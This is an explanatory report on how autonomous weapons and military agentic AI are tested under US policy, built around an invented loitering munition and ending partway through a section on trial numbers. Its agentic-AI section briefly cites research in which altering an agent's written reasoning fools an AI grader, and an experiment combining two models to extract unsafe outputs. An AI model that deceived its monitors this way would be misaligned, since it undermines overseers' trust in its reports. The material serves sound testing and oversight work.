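# Testing autonomous weapons against enemy action, unintended engagements and unauthorised interference

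## What the rules require and what the terms mean

An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Before a military puts one into service, it needs evidence that the weapon does what commanders intend, keeps doing so when an enemy tries to defeat it, and seldom strikes unintended targets, and that outsiders cannot tamper with it or take it over. Engineers and officials gather this evidence through checks and trials known as verification, validation, test and evaluation.

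States have not agreed on what the programme has to cover, and international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The most detailed public rules come from the United States. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), effective from 25 January 2023. The directive is internal policy that binds the armed services and the department's agencies. It sets conditions for autonomous weapons rather than banning them. Senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use. The department now calls itself the Department of War, and recent documents use that name.

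### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to select and engage targets in this way since the early 1990s. It detects enemy radar signals and destroys the radar emitting them. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026), Noah Tan writes that the Harpy is arguably an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's technical definition, since no person picks out the particular radar.

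A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track potential targets, rank the targets it has been given, time the shot and steer itself through the last seconds of flight. Early versions of the Switchblade 600 were semi-autonomous. The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a small armed drone that can circle over an area before it dives on a target. According to Just Security, operators flew these versions for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive, when the weapon could keep following the selected target even if its data link failed.

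The directive counts an operator as having selected a target if they choose a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not if they choose only a type of target, such as one model of tank. To make the tests easier to picture, this report uses an invented loitering munition that searches a box of 10 km by 10 km for up to 40 minutes for one type of air-defence vehicle, and may strike without further human approval. The munition is autonomous because the soldier who launches it has chosen a kind of vehicle and a place, but no particular vehicle. It would still be autonomous if the soldier could watch the search and call off a strike. The directive calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon and treats it as a subtype of autonomous weapon.

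The same drone can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how it is set up and operated. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a family of drones called Altius that can carry out the whole sequence from search to attack. Its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that an operator must still make the final decision to engage or abort. Altius is semi-autonomous when used this way, but a change in procedure or settings might make it autonomous. Officials treat a weapon with both modes as autonomous when deciding what approval it needs, so its testers must produce evidence for the mode in which no person selects the target.

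Outsiders often cannot tell which mode a weapon was in. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this. Accounts of the V2U, a Russian loitering munition, also conflict. Ukrainian intelligence has described it as autonomous. However, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande judge in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest with the V2U.

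### Verification, validation and the two kinds of testing

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Suppose the specification for the invented munition contains the line "the search ends after 40 minutes". An engineer verifies this by running the clock in heat and cold, on a weak battery and after a processor restart, and confirming each time that the search ends on time.

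Validation is checking that the system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. The 40-minute limit may itself be the mistake. If commanders launch the munition only after a reconnaissance flight has shown that the roads in the box are empty, and civilian traffic in the villages concerned returns within 20 minutes, the munition will spend the second half of every search flying over roads full of people whom nobody planned for. It will then fail validation, even though its clock works perfectly and it has passed verification.

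Developmental testing takes place during design to find faults and fix them. The programme office and its contractors run most of it. They might park a target vehicle on bare ground, fly the munition over it, find that the image-recognition software misses the vehicle when the sun is low, alter the software and fly again. Operational testing comes later, to determine whether the weapon is fit for use when ordinary military users operate it under realistic conditions. A crew with normal training plans the mission, launches at night or in rain, and faces people who play the enemy. Such a trial may show that tired soldiers enter the corners of the search box in the wrong order. The engineers who built the software would be unlikely to make that error, and inspecting the code might not reveal it.

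Verification and validation are questions that testers answer during developmental and operational testing. Most verification happens in developmental testing and much of the validation in operational testing, though the overlap is considerable.

### The testing clauses

The central clause requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon to undergo rigorous hardware and software verification and validation, and realistic developmental and operational testing. Together with training and doctrine, these must provide "sufficient confidence" in the weapon's behaviour against an enemy, within its limits and when failures occur.

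The weapon must function as anticipated in realistic surroundings "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A countermeasure is anything an enemy does from outside the system to make it fail, such as setting out decoys or jamming its radio. The word "adaptive" rules out a trial in which the pretend enemy follows a fixed script, because a real enemy would change its behaviour after the first strikes. The word "practicable" means that testers don't have to cover every trick anyone can imagine, though people can still disagree about which tricks a given enemy could really carry out.

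The weapon must also complete its engagements within a period of time, a geographic area and other constraints that match what its commanders and operators intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing. For the invented munition, this means proving that it breaks off at minute 40 and at the edge of the box. This is hard to prove because a munition with a wrong estimate of its own position can leave the box while its software still registers it as inside. If the radio link is down, no operator can supply further input, so the munition must end the engagement.

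The weapon must also be robust enough to minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures. Better recognition software makes the munition less likely to attack a lorry by mistake, while a smaller warhead, or a routine that steers the munition into open ground when something goes wrong, reduces the harm a failure causes.

A later part of the directive adds detail, and applies it whatever purchasing route a programme takes, so that a quick prototype purchase brings no exemption:

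- The tests must include an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that arises when the parts of a system act on one another or on their surroundings.
- Cyber testing must be iterative, which in practice means repeating it as the design changes.
- Where a weapon contains artificial intelligence (AI), testers must confirm that the AI is robust according to its design requirements, and that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new input data.

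The rules demand quick reprogramming because an enemy can make recognition software obsolete by repainting its vehicles, and because faults that show up in use need fast correction. Every correction changes the weapon that the testers examined, so the directive requires new testing after changes.

A further clause calls for the design to include appropriate safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, along with controls that operators can understand and technology that the relevant personnel can audit. Anti-tamper mechanisms make it hard to open, copy or alter the hardware and software. To be appropriate, the measures must be consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by unauthorised parties. A munition that can wreck one vehicle therefore needs less protection than a launcher with dozens of long-range missiles, even if both use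 the same recognition software. Officials who review a weapon before its development must also check that the test plans meet a standard consistent with those consequences.

The Department of Defense does not put a number on "sufficient confidence". Its directive sets no maximum rate of wrong strikes and no minimum number of trials. It leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Each programme and its overseers therefore have to define what counts as sufficient.

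### Failure and unintended engagement

In these clauses, a failure is an actual or perceived loss or degradation of intended functions, or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". The words "intended or designed" include cases in which the weapon follows its design exactly but the design is wrong, as with the 40-minute clock.

An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. It includes collateral damage (harm to people or things near the target) beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Many failures do not involve an unintended engagement, such as when a munition circles for 40 minutes and fails to find an enemy vehicle in plain view.

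The directive gives a single long list of causes of failure, from human error to unanticipated situations on the battlefield. These causes can be grouped by source, and each group needs different tests.

| Source of the trouble | Causes in the directive's list | What testers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| No enemy involved | Human error, faulty human-machine interaction, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, unanticipated situations | Run many trials in conditions typical of real use, and count the errors |
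| An enemy acting from outside the system | Jamming, spoofing, decoys, other countermeasures | Let a red team choose the conditions and try to defeat the weapon |
| Someone gaining access to the system | Cyber-attacks, infiltration of the industrial supply chain | Examine code, parts and suppliers, and try to break in |

Jamming means drowning a radio signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it, and spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. A red team is a group of testers who play the enemy.

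Accidents and enemy action need separate tests because a failure rate measured in trials can predict only the first. If the munition mistakes a lorry for its target in a certain share of trials, and the trials resemble real use, that share is a fair estimate of how often it will do so in the field. But an enemy who discovers a kind of netting that hides its vehicles will put it on all of them, and an average over trials in which that netting rarely appeared does not predict how the weapon will perform in the next battle. The more useful evidence is how hard capable people tried to defeat the weapon and what they found.

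Unauthorised interference requires a different kind of testing. A flaw in how the munition accepts new software may go unexploited through ten thousand successful flights, then let an intruder take control of every munition with the same code within hours. More flights would not reveal the flaw, so someone has to look for it directly in the software, the electronics and the companies that supplied them.

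The groups overlap in some cases. A hillside or a jammer may degrade communications, and the munition's receiver may register the same loss of signal either way. Separating the groups is still useful for planning, because a programme may have excellent results for one row of the table and no evidence for another.

At the end of its definition of failure, the directive defines minimising failure as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It expressly rejects meeting this standard with a weapon that avoids wrong targets by never firing. Test reports therefore have to give both how often the weapon strikes what it should and how often it strikes what it should not, because a programme can improve either one at the expense of the other.

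### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Most of this structure dates from the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Breaking Defense, a trade news site, reported that the 2023 rewrite grew from 15 pages to 24 but imposed no major new limits on the development of autonomous weapons. That is a fair description of the policy as a whole, but several small changes in wording matter for testers.

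The best example is the wording on outsiders, which changed from "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" in 2012 to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" in 2023. An intruder who deletes the target vehicle from the invented munition's memory, or slows the clock that ends its search, interferes with its operation without taking control of it. A test plan based on the 2012 wording could concentrate on whether someone might seize the munition and redirect it. Under the 2023 wording, testers also have to ask whether anyone without authority can alter what it does, including by making it useless.

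The 2012 text required only that a weapon complete engagements within an intended timeframe, so a munition that stopped on time but outside the intended area would have met its wording. The newer text also requires engagements to stay within the intended geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints.

In 2012, the definition of an unintended engagement covered a use of force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that the operators did not intend as targets. The 2023 definition is wider because it does not require damage. A munition that dives on a school bus and misses counts under the 2023 definition, but arguably not under the 2012 one. The change helps anyone estimating the rate of wrong strikes from a limited number of trials, because near misses are evidence of the same fault as hits.

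The 2012 measures "will ensure" that weapons behave as described, whereas the 2023 measures provide "sufficient confidence" that they will, which is a more modest claim for testing to support. The later wording is more realistic, because no finite set of trials can ensure how a weapon will behave in every battle, but it is also easier to satisfy with little evidence.

The requirements on AI are also new. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's own account of the update, quotes an official who expected AI to play an increasing role in a range of systems but noted that not every autonomous weapon will use it. The Harpy, which homes on a radar signal, shows that such a weapon may need little AI.

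### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another revision of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until about 3 September, to issue the update and required a review every year after that. On 13 August the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives, still showed the version of 25 January 2023. No updated text had come to public notice by early December 2026. Until one does, people outside the government can measure a test plan only against the 2023 wording.

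The memorandum also gave the director of national intelligence and the secretary of war, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, 120 days, until about 3 October 2026, to submit standardised methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI in national security. The president's science and technology assistant and the national cyber director are to review the methods before publication. The methods are to be published only "where appropriate" and at a suitable level of classification, so the public may never see them. The memorandum's requirement covers national security AI in general and does not mention weapons separately.

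Some of the memorandum's definitions could make the tests stricter. The White House defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The 2023 directive requires testers to confirm that AI is robust according to its design requirements, which might cover only clear weather and open country. If the updated directive adopts the new definition, testers of the invented munition would also have to find out how it performs in fog or over a town.

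### Does targeting software count as a weapon?

The order to revise the directive started a dispute about what it should cover. Armies increasingly use software that combines reports from many sensors, proposes targets and assigns weapons to them. In the Pentagon, the Maven Smart System, which became a formal programme in March 2026, does part of this work. Writing for CSIS, Bondar and Mande argue that people still take "autonomous weapon" to mean the drone or munition that delivers the force, although the decision to strike is moving into the software that commands it. They would extend the definition to any agent, in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated.

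In Just Security the same month, Tan proposes a lighter revision. He would keep the existing categories and have the department state where it places AI systems that plan and carry out several steps of an attack. He also wants a tighter definition of "specific target group". In his example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected.

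The existing text can support either side. The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapon systems, and a program that only recommends targets seems to belong to the second group. But a semi-autonomous weapon must attack targets that an operator has selected, and the directive defines an operator as a person. A missile that flies to coordinates chosen by software rather than a person therefore does not fit the semi-autonomous category, however simple the missile is. That reading favours Tan because it covers the case without a new definition.

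For testing, however, Bondar and Mande have the stronger argument. Trials of the missile would show that it hits the coordinates it receives, but not whether the software picked the right coordinates or whether an enemy could feed the software false sensor reports. Unless the directive's clauses on adaptive adversaries and unauthorised interference also apply to the software, a programme could test the missile thoroughly without testing how the target is chosen.

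In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, includes this statement and describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the military approved in April without announcing it. But in the revised doctrine, the military envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

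## How a test plan is built

Each programme decides in its test plan how much evidence counts as "sufficient confidence". In the United States the top-level document is the test and evaluation master plan. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, the programme office uses it to record responsibilities, the schedule, the resources, the certificates that testing depends on, and how developmental and operational tests fit together. Test organisations then write detailed plans for particular series of trials.

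Planners first state the mission and the conditions in which the weapon has to work, and derive measurable requirements from these. They list what could go wrong and what an enemy might try, choose a test for each item, set the pass marks, and record what they left untested. They usually repeat these steps because early trials reveal untestable requirements.

### Which guidance binds and which advises

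The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since 9 December 2024, sets the binding rules for building a test plan. It governs operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage it does to its targets. All parts of the department, including the armed services, must follow the manual, and a programme on the department's oversight list needs approval from the director of operational test and evaluation before it departs from the procedures.

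The manual requires testers to examine an AI model as part of the complete system, but says only that tests of the model on its own "may include" those it lists. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, such as photographs marked "target" or "lorry". It does not apply to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or generative AI, although weapons that use either must still satisfy Directive 3000.09. The department intends to update the manual when test procedures for these methods mature.

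Two Department of Defense guidebooks on developmental testing are only advisory. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* came out in February 2025. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, which states that it "is not a directive", followed in September 2025. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's policy on AI, had announced four frameworks in May 2024. They deal with testing the AI model, its integration into a system, its human users, and the whole capability in operations. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* presents them as guides to what to consider in a test strategy.

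The manual requires live-fire testers to try counter-AI techniques, including poisoned data and inputs that deceive the model. The February guidebook only advises measuring a model's worst performance separately from its average, so a programme short of money or time could skip that work without breaking a rule.

### The mission and the operating envelope

The operating envelope is the stated set of places, times, weather, targets, surroundings and enemy actions in which the weapon has to work. The mission of the invented loitering munition is to destroy an air-defence vehicle that reconnaissance has recently reported in an area, before friendly helicopters cross it. The crew can abort an attack while the radio link works. Its envelope might look like this, with every figure made up for illustration:

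| Condition | Inside the envelope | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A box of 10 km by 10 km, farmland with scattered villages | Towns of more than 5,000 people |
| Time | Day or night, up to 40 minutes of search | Anything after minute 40 |
| Weather | Wind up to 12 metres per second, light rain, visibility of 3 km or more | Fog, heavy rain, snow on the ground |
| Target | One type of air-defence vehicle, parked or moving, in three known paint schemes | Other variants on the same chassis |
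| Surroundings | Up to 200 other vehicles in the box, including lorries, tractors and buses | Friendly units with the same type of vehicle |
| Enemy action | Nets, decoys, jamming, false navigation signals | Laser attack on the camera |

Each entry needs supporting evidence. If the planners write "light rain", somebody has to fly the munition in light rain or explain why other evidence is enough. The right-hand column shows commanders the limits of that evidence.

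Engineers can describe the operating envelope of most machines by its edges, because behaviour inside it changes smoothly and they know where to expect exceptions. Aircraft designers, for example, know from physics to expect sudden changes near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems advises testers not to expect such predictability from machine learning. A small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. The limits of acceptable performance may appear at scattered points throughout the envelope instead of at its edge, and usually no theory predicts where. The munition might recognise its target at noon and at dusk but lose it for twenty minutes in mid-afternoon, when the shadow of the radar mast falls across the hull.

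### Requirements that someone can measure

From this envelope the planners might derive six requirements, again with invented numbers:

1. When a target vehicle stands in the open inside the box, the munition attacks it in at least 80 per cent of searches.
2. The munition attacks anything other than the target type in no more than 1 search in 1,000.
3. It starts no attack after minute 40 or more than 50 metres outside the box, even if it has lost satellite navigation.
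4. When the enemy uses the nets, decoys and jammers on an agreed threat list, it still attacks the target in at least 60 per cent of searches and still meets requirement 2.
5. It loads only software and mission files that carry a valid digital signature from an authorised unit, and it will not arm if that check fails.
6. After the standard course, crews correctly predict in at least 90 per cent of test situations whether the munition would attack. With a working link, they abort a wrong attack within 5 seconds of its first appearance on their screen in at least 95 per cent of cases.

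The first two requirements are in tension. The February guidebook gives the example of an imaginary detector for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards the developers for catching every attack, training will penalise missed attacks heavily, and the detector may raise so many false alarms that troops cannot use it. The department therefore advises testers to find out what the developers are trying to maximise and what the contract pays for. It also suggests that developers train several models with different penalties for each kind of error. Commanders can then compare the trade-offs and choose the one that suits the mission, which may not be the one an engineer would consider most balanced.

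The Department of Defense's manual requires the test strategy to include the measures that developers use. Recall is the share of real targets that the model finds, and precision is the share of its target reports that are correct. Under the manual, the programme should also explain how it will derive further measures for its mission. The standard ones are not enough, because precision depends on how common targets are. Suppose the munition's recognition model finds 95 per cent of target vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of other vehicles for targets. On a stored set with equal numbers of both, about 98 per cent of its target reports will be right. But the search box may contain one target among 200 other vehicles. The model will then produce, on average, 0.95 correct reports and 4 false ones, so fewer than one report in five will be right.

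The same model is being used on a different mix of vehicles. A contractor could truthfully claim 98 per cent precision for the model, even though a munition that acted on its every report could not meet requirement 2. The munition would need a further check, such as several looks from different angles, and the testers would have to measure the error rate of the whole search.

### Hazards, threats and pass marks

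The Department of Defense's manual requires a risk assessment that starts from the mission, and planners use this assessment to decide where to test hardest. One method in the September guidebook is system-theoretic process analysis. Analysts diagram which parts of the system control which others, then ask how each command could be wrong, late or missing. For example, the munition's "end the search" command could come late if the processor restarts in flight and the clock resets to zero.

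The planners then match each item on the list to a test and a pass mark. For the munition, part of the result might be:

| Hazard or threat | Main tests | Invented pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The munition takes a lorry for its target | Images that the developers have never seen, then flights over mixed traffic | Requirement 2, with the statistical uncertainty stated |
| It drifts out of the box | Lost and false navigation signals on a test bench, then flights | No attack beyond the 50-metre margin in any trial |
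| The clock restarts in flight | Power cuts at many points in a simulated search | The search ends by minute 40 every time |
| An enemy hides or imitates the target | A red team with a free choice of methods from the threat list | 60 per cent success, and no method that reliably causes wrong attacks |
| An intruder alters a mission file | Inspection of the code and attempts to break in | No altered file loads |
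| The crew misjudges what the munition will do | Trials with newly trained crews | Requirement 6 |

The pass marks differ in kind. Requirement 2 sets a rate, so the strength of a test record with no failures depends on the number of trials. The clock has to work every time, and engineers can check much of its logic directly. The plan should also specify how many skilled people will be on the red team, how long they will have and what equipment they will use, since finding nothing in an afternoon shows very little.

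Planners cannot try every combination of conditions, but combinatorial testing, one of the techniques in the manual, reduces the number of trials they need. If light, ground cover, viewing angle and the target's posture each have three settings, there are 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen trials can include every pair of settings at least once. These trials catch a fault that appears whenever the sun is low and the crops are tall, but may miss one that also requires the vehicle to be facing away.

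In conventional trials, testers measure performance under selected conditions and assume that it varies smoothly between them. The department warns in the February guidebook that this assumption makes machine-learning systems look more predictable than they are. It recommends adding a search in which each result guides the next test. If the recognition software becomes less certain when a lorry carries a ladder, the testers try a longer ladder, then a different angle, until the munition attacks when it should not or they run out of time. Such a search finds examples of failure but gives little indication of how often they will occur in use, so the plan needs both kinds of test for the same requirement.

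Planners should set the pass marks before the trials, because a team that is behind schedule will be tempted to call whatever it measured good enough. The manual requires operational testers to define when their testing is adequate, but leaves the numbers to each programme. Its two example measures are how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the real operating environment.

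The plan ends with a list of untested conditions. The manual does not explicitly require this list, but a good plan has one. The manual does require testers to define the whole operational space and give a rationale for how the system performs across it. It also requires "model cards", short documents that describe a model's capabilities and limitations. For the munition, the list might read: no flights below −5 °C; no trials with more than 60 vehicles in the box; third paint scheme tested only in simulation. A commander who may not otherwise know about these gaps can then decide whether to wait for more tests, restrict the munition to the tested conditions or accept the risk.

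### What each stage of testing adds

Testers usually start by running the recognition model alone on stored images. The Department of Defense's manual separates the data into four sets. Developers train the model on the training set and adjust it with the validation set. "Validation" here has a narrower meaning than checking a system against users' needs. Developers share the test set with the testers so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth set, the independent test set, to themselves. It shares no items with the other three and mixes familiar conditions with new ones and faulty inputs. Testers must withhold this set because developers who know what it contains may fit the model to it, even unintentionally.

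Testing on stored images is inexpensive, and a computer can process many thousands of them overnight. But these tests do not show what happens when the camera vibrates in flight. They also miss conditions that the people who collected the images overlooked. If every photograph of the air-defence vehicle comes from summer exercises, testing on an independent set from the same exercises will not reveal that the model fails against brown winter fields.

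The next stage joins the model to the navigation software, the clock, the arming circuit and the crew's screen. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) calls this systems integration testing, which covers the reliability, functionality, interoperability, compatibility and security of a model within a system. Faults appear at this stage that no part has on its own. For example, the model may report a target half a second late, after the munition has turned, so the navigation software places the target at the wrong spot on the ground. Engineers may also have compressed the model to fit a small processor, and the manual requires testers to consider how this affects its performance. A test on office computers will not show whether the munition's processor overheats after half an hour.

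In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the real flight computer, and often the real camera and receivers, sit on a bench while a simulator feeds them pictures and signals as if they were flying. Testers can cut the power in the middle of a dive, or take away satellite navigation in minute 39, and repeat the trial hundreds of times without losing a munition. The manual calls for this mix of live equipment and simulation so that testers can explore failures safely. But the simulator contains only what its programmers thought to include, so testers have to check it against real flights.

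On the range, the munition flies in real wind and light over real vehicles. Testers may find that heat rising from a road blurs the picture, or that dust from a moving lorry hides its outline. But safety staff clear the range of civilians, so traffic has to come from hired drivers or remote-controlled vehicles. Planners limit jamming that could disturb aircraft nearby. Every flight covers the same few hills, and each one costs too much for testers to run enough of them to catch rare errors.

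In operational tests, ordinary troops use the munition. CDAO describes these tests as representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries. Crews may draw the search box from an old map, or load yesterday's mission file because its name looks like today's. The earlier stages would probably miss such mistakes. But a few weeks of these tests cannot measure an error that occurs once in 1,000 searches, expose a hidden flaw in the code, or cover tricks the enemy has not yet invented.

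Operational tests also come late, when changes are most expensive. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems therefore urges programmes to involve testers from the start, before the design is settled. Programmes also repeat stages, because developers normally train several models before finding a satisfactory one, and each new model starts again with tests on the stored images. The manual requires test plans to state when, how and how often developers train the models, and which earlier tests will be repeated afterwards.

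### Testing "appropriate human judgment"

The directive requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers cannot measure this as written. "Appropriate" depends on the target, the place and the time available, and has no unit. Judgment happens in a person's head, so pressing a button does not prove that an operator exercised it. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems lists subjective, incomplete or untestable requirements among the main difficulties in the field.

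Testers therefore measure the conditions that make judgment possible. The Department of Defense's manual requires operational testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it performs outside its expected range. They must also evaluate whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm, and whether the instructions are good enough. Requirement 6 for the invented munition expresses the first two of these as numbers. The February guidebook adds measures of users' stress and workload, and of whether they trust the system about as much as its performance justifies.

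When a weapon needs no approval to strike, its crew exercises most of their judgment before launch. Giving crews 20 mission orders, six of which they should refuse, would test that judgment better than watching them at the abort button. In one of the six, friendly troops in the search area drive the same type of vehicle as the target. In another, a market will open there before the search ends. The testers would count the bad missions that crews launch and the good ones they turn down, and would ask for their reasons, because a crew can reach a good result by luck. The February guidebook similarly says that when people and machines work together, a good outcome is limited evidence unless testers also know that the decision behind it was sound.

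All of these are indirect measures of judgment. A crew might predict the munition's behaviour perfectly and still send it somewhere that a responsible commander would not. The department also acknowledges in its September guidebook that measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are neither comprehensive nor mature. The testers can report how well crews understood the weapon and how often they chose well. Senior officials then have to decide whether that amounts to an appropriate level of judgment.

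### When the software plans its own steps

The steps so far suit a munition with one fixed job better than they suit agentic software. An AI agent receives a goal, chooses its own steps, uses other programs as tools, and may keep a memory and hand tasks to other agents. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, which will use such agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines what that testing would require.

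The researchers screened 26 documents, mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. The practices rest on eight assumptions, including that testers can set bounds on a system's behaviour and inputs in advance, that repeated trials are comparable, that testing the parts of a system shows how the whole will behave, and that a person can supervise the result. The researchers argue that agents weaken all eight. Their study leaves out narrow rule-based systems and conventional machine learning, so it would cover an agent that decided where to place the munition's search box, but not the munition itself.

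Richard and colleagues conclude that testing cannot yet support a broad claim that such a system is reliable. They propose ten narrower claims instead, which would add several requirements to a test plan. One is that the envelope must state the agent's role and the limits of its authority, because similar-looking actions may have very different consequences. In their example, an agent proposes to reassign a maintenance unit moving between support areas, and also to reassign the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who treats both as "reassign a unit" and samples only the first will miss the danger in the second.

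Testers also have to judge the agent's whole path, since an acceptable answer can follow an unsafe step. A second AI model can do this at scale by grading the record of what the agent did. But altering the agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, can raise such a grader's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent, according to work the researchers cite. They consider these graders better suited to sorting results than to certifying a system. For the most serious actions, they suggest writing rules that a separate program enforces before the agent can act.

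An agent that carries its memory from one watch to the next may behave differently a month after its tests, even if nobody has changed the software and nothing has triggered a new test. The plan therefore needs a baseline, which testers obtain by running the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory. After fielding, operators compare the agent's behaviour with that baseline. The plan should also state when the evidence expires and who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The researchers say it is still unresolved how large a change in behaviour should prompt new tests.

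Staged testing is also less effective for systems made up of AI agents. When engineers connect a camera to a computer, a fixed specification describes what passes between them, and testers can check both sides against it. Agents, however, often send each other messages in ordinary language that they compose at the time. Richard and colleagues imagine three agents that separately plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is sound, but the plans assume different timetables, and the fault appears only when another agent combines them. In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt that the paper cites, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two AI models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The experiment tested deliberate misuse of two models, so its figures do not apply to military systems, but they support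 testing the complete system as well as each agent.

The researchers reasoned mostly from how agents work and how testers describe their methods. They ran no trials of their own, saw no classified programmes, and acknowledge that many of the proposed remedies have never been tested in military conditions. Their argument about memory is still hard to dismiss because it follows from the design. A system that stores new material and acts on it is no longer the system that the testers examined. The researchers largely left out methods for testing human supervision, but they warn that a high approval rate may mean either that the agent is reliable or that its operators have stopped checking. They recommend recording how often operators reject the agent's proposals, and why.

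## How many trials are needed and what simulation adds

Some requirements need very few trials. Requirement 1 for the invented munition is that it attack a target in the open in at least 80 per cent of searches. A munition that succeeded only 80 per cent of the time would have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 14 times in a row, so 14 straight successes are good evidence that it does better. Requirement 2 is that it attack the wrong thing in no more than 1 search in 1,000. Similarly good evidence for that requires almost 3,000 searches without a wrong attack.

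### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose the munition makes a wrong attack in a share *p* of searches. The chance that one search passes without a wrong attack is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent searches all do so is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence look for the number of trials at which a weapon exactly at the permitted limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

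(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a limit of 1 in 1,000 this gives 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995 trials. For small *p*, *n* is about 3/*p*, because the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. After *n* clean trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. For example, a team with 300 clean searches can claim a rate below about 1 in 100.

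If one failure occurs, testers add the chance of no failures to the chance of exactly one, *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), and find the *n* at which the sum falls to 0.05.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

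Testers have to choose a column, and so the number of wrong attacks they will allow, before they start. If a team plans 2,995 searches but responds to one wrong attack by flying about 1,750 more to reach the next column, a munition with a true rate of exactly 1 wrong attack in 1,000 searches has two chances to pass. Its overall chance of passing rises from 5 per cent to nearly 8.

A test that allows no failures can also fail good weapons. A munition that makes a wrong attack once in 2,000 searches has half the error rate that requirement 2 allows, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 searches without a wrong attack. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000. A programme that expects its munition to be only somewhat better than the requirement should therefore plan more trials and allow a few failures.

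### How many weapons a programme can fire

The Small Diameter Bomb II is a 250-pound American glide bomb that uses radar, an infrared camera and a laser sensor to find its target. F-15E crews released 59 of the bombs in trials between June 2018 and May 2019. In its report for fiscal year 2019, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, counted 45 successes, 9 failures and 5 "no tests", which it excluded because the test arrangements had affected the result.

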